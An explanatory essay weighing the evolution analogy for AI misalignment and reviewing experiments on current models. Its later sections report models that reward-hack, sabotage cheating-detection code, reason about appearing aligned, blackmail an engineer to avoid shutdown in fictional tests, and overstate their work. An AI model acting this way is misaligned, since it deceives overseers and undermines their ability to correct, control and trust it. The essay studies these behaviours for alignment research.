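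Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a wider audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The economist Robin Hanson paraphrased its core argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* In his paraphrase, knowing that a mind came from natural selection or from training tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Just as nobody could easily have predicted that people would like sucralose, the argument goes, we can't predict what an AI that we start today will want once it is powerful enough to kill us.

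Put together, the argument has seven steps:

1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by one criterion, inclusive fitness.
2. People came to pursue other things, such as food, sex and status, which used to go with fitness.
3. As people's abilities grew, they gained options such as contraception, and what they pursued led to fitness less reliably.
4. AI training resembles natural selection in that it favours systems for how they behave, without directly controlling their aims.
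5. So a system trained on one criterion can come to pursue something else, and the difference may show only when the system has new options.
6. Growing abilities do not pull a system's aims back towards what its designers intended.
7. So very capable AI will by default pursue aims other than its designers', with catastrophic results.

Step 7 is a stronger conclusion than step 5 because it is about what will happen unless someone finds a way to prevent it, not just what can happen.

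### How much can one case support?

One example is enough to show that something is possible. People pursue things other than fitness, so a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. To apply this to AI, we need only the resemblance in step 4, which Hubinger and colleagues express roughly as follows. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

E[O(π_θ)]

where π_θ is the behaviour that the weights produce, O is the score for that behaviour, and E is the average over the training situations. The system's own goal, if it has one, affects the score only through its behaviour. Two systems with different goals and the same behaviour in training get the same score.

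The strong conclusion also requires an estimate of how often training goes wrong and how badly. Suppose someone finds two views equally likely. On the gloomy view, processes of this kind produce a mind with the wrong aims 90% of the time, and on the cheerful view they do so 30% of the time. The chance of wrong aims in the next case is then 60%. One observed failure makes the gloomy view three times as likely as the cheerful one, which raises the chance to 75%. If there is only a 50% chance that AI training is the same kind of process, the chance of wrong aims rises to 67.5% instead.

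One case is evidence, but in this example most of the final figure comes from what the person already believed. "Wrong aims" can mean anything from a slight taste for flattery to a wish to be rid of people, so it takes a separate argument to show that divergence would lead to catastrophe.

Writers disagree about whether other species count as further cases. One critic of the analogy's more optimistic readers notes that evolution kept the brains of every other species mostly aligned with genetic fitness. Yudkowsky would answer that none of those species has general intelligence, so none gained the options that exposed the misalignment in humans. He complains that critics give weight to examples that lack the trait in question.

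That is a fair reason to take the human case seriously, but we can't tell from one case which feature of human evolution produced the gap. It may be a feature that AI training shares, such as scoring behaviour alone, or one that it lacks. To find out, we have to compare how the two processes work.

### Selection and gradient descent, step by step

| | Natural selection | AI training |
| --- | --- | --- |
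| What the process adjusts | A genome, which guides the growth of a brain | The network's weights themselves |
| Feedback at each step | Which individuals left more offspring | A separate correction for every weight |
| Criterion | Reproducing more than rivals | Whatever the developers choose to score |
| Inspection and correction | Nobody does either | Developers test, examine and retrain |
| Knowledge of the intended goal | No human ancestor had it | Language models pick up a good deal of it from text |

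A tiny network with two weights, 2 and 1, illustrates the difference in feedback between gradient descent and natural selection. The network multiplies two inputs by these weights and adds the results. Given the inputs 1 and 3, it outputs 5, but the right answer is 10. Gradient descent works out how much a small change in each weight would reduce the error and corrects each weight in proportion. With a modest step size, the weights become 2.25 and 1.75, and the output rises to 7.5. Selection could only act on random variants as they arose, favouring those that happened to come closer to 10. This would be slow with two weights and far less practical with the billions in modern networks.

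In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that selection among early humans could add only a handful of bits of information to the genes per generation. They think gradient descent adds more information to a model in a thousand batches of text than selection adds to genes in a thousand generations. All the information added by selection also had to fit into three billion letters of DNA, or about 750 megabytes. Stored at two bytes each, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 language model, take up about a thousand times as much space.

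Hubinger and colleagues thought the genome's small size might help to explain why people don't want fitness itself. Our ancestors couldn't perceive DNA, so to make them want fitness, selection would have had to encode a whole theory of inheritance in the genome. A neural network can get this kind of information from its training data. This difference weakens the analogy between evolution and AI training, and it is a reason to worry less about AI than the analogy suggests.

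Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference makes AI more dangerous. Early humans had to look like good friends, and genes for real friendliness were a compact way to do this, because a genome has no room for a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of conversational habits, so it can produce a system that sounds friendly without anything like friendship behind it. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement, makes a similar point about empathy. A human brain can model another person by reusing the machinery it has for itself, but an AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to reuse.

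Both arguments are plausible, because a process that can teach a system more can teach it more of anything. But they count against using human evolution as a forecast. If small genomes explain much of both human kindness and human indifference to fitness, AI systems could differ from us in either respect. Yudkowsky foresaw the objection about information in 2022 and dismissed it as a rationalisation by people who were ignoring the one relevant case. That doesn't answer the objection, because even if human evolution is the only relevant case, it may have turned out as it did for reasons that don't apply to AI.

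### Who chooses the criterion?

The criterion of natural selection stays fixed while the traits it favours change, as in Sotala's examples of moths and bacteria. But AI developers choose their criterion and can change it when they dislike the result. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, therefore compares them to dog breeders. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what situations they face, just as developers decide what text and tasks to train on. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

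The evidence from dogs is encouraging, but it comes from dogs of ordinary intelligence. The essay concedes that a superintelligent dog might not pursue a world that people would like, and might, for example, replace us with better owners.

The score a developer chooses for training may also misstate what the developer wants. Evolution had no such problem, because nobody intended anything by natural selection. Companies, for example, want chatbots that people enjoy using, but a model trained to please may agree with a user's delusions. Hubinger and colleagues call the match between the score and the designers' intentions outer alignment, and the match between the score and the system's own goal inner alignment. The evolutionary case bears only on inner alignment.

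Developers can also train against behaviour they dislike when they see it in a model. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope points out that evolution had no chance to penalise a taste for ice cream, because there was none in the ancestral environment. This is a large difference, but it helps only with behaviour that developers notice, so the developers of the maze program would have to think of trying a blue door.

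Yudkowsky replied in *AGI Ruin* that developers can score only what a system does, and that they have no general way to give it a particular goal or check that it has that goal. Soares accepts that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee problems, but he found the proposals of the time inadequate. Some tools for looking inside networks now exist, and the essay on selective breeding cites research that traces human-understandable concepts through a model as it works. Researchers can use these tools to look for problems, but finding a concept in a network doesn't by itself show which goals the concept serves.

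### Knowing the goal and wanting it

People don't want inclusive fitness as such partly because none of their ancestors had the concept. That reason doesn't apply to a language model. Before developers train a model to behave as they want, they train it to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which teaches it a great deal about what people value. Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in 2025, could define inclusive fitness very well and list what people would want from an improved dog.

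An agent can know what someone wants without wanting it too. Yudkowsky and Soares note in their supplement that a model doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people say. Modern humans are another example. As Soares puts it, clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their love of good food with calculations about reproduction.

A language model, however, has the relevant concepts before its developers begin to shape its behaviour as an assistant, whereas people learned about fitness long after selection had shaped their drives. Each person also learns about it after childhood has shaped their values. Training can therefore strengthen the link between a concept and the model's behaviour, which selection could never do for fitness.

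Hubinger and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. A system understands the criterion it is trained on but pursues something else, and it behaves well during training only because this serves its own goal. Neither a mayfly nor an early human could do this, because neither knew what the criterion was. Understanding the criterion therefore removes one cause of the gap between human goals and genetic fitness, but it also makes possible a kind of failure that evolution never produced.

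### Is a childhood the better comparison?

Pope thinks the usual argument compares AI training with the wrong process. A genome builds a brain that learns, and the learning is what resembles training. The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees in his review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), where he matches the two cases as follows:

| Human case | AI case |
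| --- | --- |
| Genome | The code for the network and its training |
| Learning over a lifetime | Training |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained system |
| Evolution | An automated search over a few settings in the code, if developers run one |

People who use contraception today have brains that started learning at birth, in the modern world. A forager of 50,000 years ago and a modern office worker are therefore two separate training runs with almost the same code and very different data, so we should expect them to turn out differently. This changes the usual account of contraception, in which selection trained people in the ancestral environment and they then behaved differently in a new one.

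The argument works better for values than for drives. People form their political ideals mostly during their own lifetimes, but their taste for sugar comes from reward circuits that selection shaped when sugar was scarce. Pope's comparison deals with the gap between reward and values, but not the gap between fitness and reward, which corresponds to the risk that developers reward the wrong thing.

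The evolutionary case also leaves out developers' control over what to reward, according to the essay on selective breeding. Parents can't rewire a child's reward circuits, which sometimes make cruelty or cheating feel good.

Pope also argues against expecting a sharp left turn in AI. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes more than a billion updates, while selection makes one slight change to the gene pool. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. If only one part in ten thousand survived, culture would still accumulate changes about 100,000 times as fast as selection. On Pope's account, human abilities took off because culture preserved a little of this learning, almost all of which had previously been lost. AI developers don't lose learning on that scale, so Pope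 argues that we shouldn't expect a similar leap.

One reply is that evolution wasn't so wasteful, because animals pass on more than their genes. Young animals imitate their parents and inherit their microbes, and young beavers grow up behind dams that earlier beavers built. If passing on more of what brains learn had been an easy gain, other species should have done more of it. Perhaps the important event was that ideas began to spread and compete among people, which started a second, much faster search on top of the genetic one. If so, something similar might happen among AIs. A commenter objected that these other channels are much weaker than speech, since a dam doesn't teach a young beaver how to build one.

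Nobody understands the human take-off well enough to settle this. Pope's figures show how large the effect of culture could have been, but they don't show that culture took off for the reason he gives. His opponents can't use the take-off as good evidence that AI will leap ahead, either.

### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks a version of the warning still applies. He replaces natural selection with Ev, a demigod of limited foresight who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each human to have close to the highest inclusive fitness possible, given what everyone else is doing. She gives them a brain that learns, along with drives such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. After testing them in Africa and adjusting a few settings, she leaves.

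When Ev, who stands for evolution, returns in 2025, she finds people taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore the land around them, and they satisfy it with video games. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Ev never managed to make fitness an explicit goal for people. This did little harm in the environment where she tested them, but it mattered more as they gained the power to change their surroundings.

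The story avoids most of the objections to the evolutionary analogy because Ev has intentions, designs drives as a developer designs rewards, and doesn't work through slow selection. The surprises come from what Byrnes describes as a loop, which future AI may share with people. People think of new ideas, judge which make sense, and build on those that do. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Each turn of the loop also creates options the designer never considered. Byrnes thinks Pope's account explains how ideas pass from person to person, but neglects how people judge and build on them.

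In 2025 Byrnes thought that public AI models didn't run this loop to any significant degree. He noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, but warned that this might soon change. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, The Decoder reported. Disproving a conjecture like this takes a good deal of judgement about ideas, but a model can do it without permanently learning from the solution, and permanent learning is the part of the loop Byrnes found most clearly missing.

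Some researchers think that alignment carries over to new situations better than abilities do. Most people don't know how to make a super-plague, but they know they don't want one. If an AI learned such preferences, they would guide it even on things that neither it nor anyone else could do yet. Byrnes replies that it matters how the AI holds these preferences. A motive to be helpful might guide it well through today's tasks but not survive years of new ideas, including ideas about what being helpful means.

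Ev also ignored her creations for 100,000 years, while developers can watch theirs. Byrnes calls this difference important, but he doubts that tests before release can show what goals a system will have after years of learning. He also expects companies to give AIs more independence, because an AI can't run a company unless it can work out new things by itself. A commenter adds that Ev's specification was crude. Language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy, which contain far more information about what people want than a sweet tooth does about fitness.

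That seems a strong reason to expect smaller surprises than Ev had. The story is best read as support for the weak conclusion, which no longer has to depend on natural selection. It supports the strong conclusion less, because how badly things went for Ev depended on how little she told her creations and how long she stayed away.

### What happens when researchers train real models

Researchers can now test AI models directly, and the essay on selective breeding concludes that no analogy can substitute for studying them. Soares tried to say in advance which results should count. A model that answers moral questions well would not impress him, because this shows only that it knows the answers. He would reconsider if scientists gained a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his picture, or perhaps if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He admits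 that sceptics of his view will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

The strong conclusion is about systems much more capable than those in any experiment so far. Experiments can still test steps in the argument for it, such as whether good behaviour carries over to new situations and whether developers can fix it when it doesn't.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when training rewards cheating. They took a model trained to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit early so that its tests appear to pass. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same time began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code meant to detect cheating,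 it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned in about half of its responses.

Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

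The experiment directly supports the weak conclusion. The score rewarded programs that passed tests, and the resulting behavior included sabotage. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks would work. The remedy is evidence against the idea that designers have little influence over what a system learns from a reward. It has no counterpart in evolution, because an explanation can't correct a beetle's response to bottles.

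In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly attributes this to Anthropic's safety training at the time, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. On this account, a model in a different kind of situation fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, which included many stories about rogue AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

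They gave Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training, then measured how often it chose an unethical option in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
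| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% or less |

Examples of the right behaviour helped surprisingly little unless they included reasons. Conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as the largest set of examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the AI had nothing to decide itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.

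Training on cases like those in the tests also improved the model's test scores more than its behaviour elsewhere. It did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. A developer who looked only at the tests could have concluded that the problem was gone. This is the maze problem again, and it supports the weak conclusion.

The success of the advice weakens the strong conclusion, because good behaviour carried over from conversations to a very different kind of task. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also carried over, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a test of blackmail alone. In another experiment, models trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results.

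Models trained on the constitution also showed signs of knowing it without fully adopting it. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and warn that the methods may become less effective as models become more capable. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, the situation MacDiarmid's team studied.

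Other work at Anthropic is less encouraging. In an update on the interpretability team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, drawn from evolution, that alignment can lag behind abilities. But Lindsey's wording allows that some training does generalize, and a trait that appears only in some contexts is far from a catastrophe.

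People who study current models closely disagree about how aligned they are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, judges most current models "pretty well aligned" despite some issues. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that models' reports of their own work on very hard tasks are often extremely misleading, although its author hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell an obviously deliberate lie.

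This disagreement may arise partly because each side has different tasks in mind. A model can be honest and considerate in conversation and still overstate what it achieved on a task that was too hard for it. According to Redwood Research, an AI's work can look better to reviewers when it cheats, even though it accomplishes less, and reviewers often miss the cheating unless told what to look for. If developers used such reviews as the score in training, they would reward models for cheating, which is also what led to the problems in MacDiarmid's experiment.
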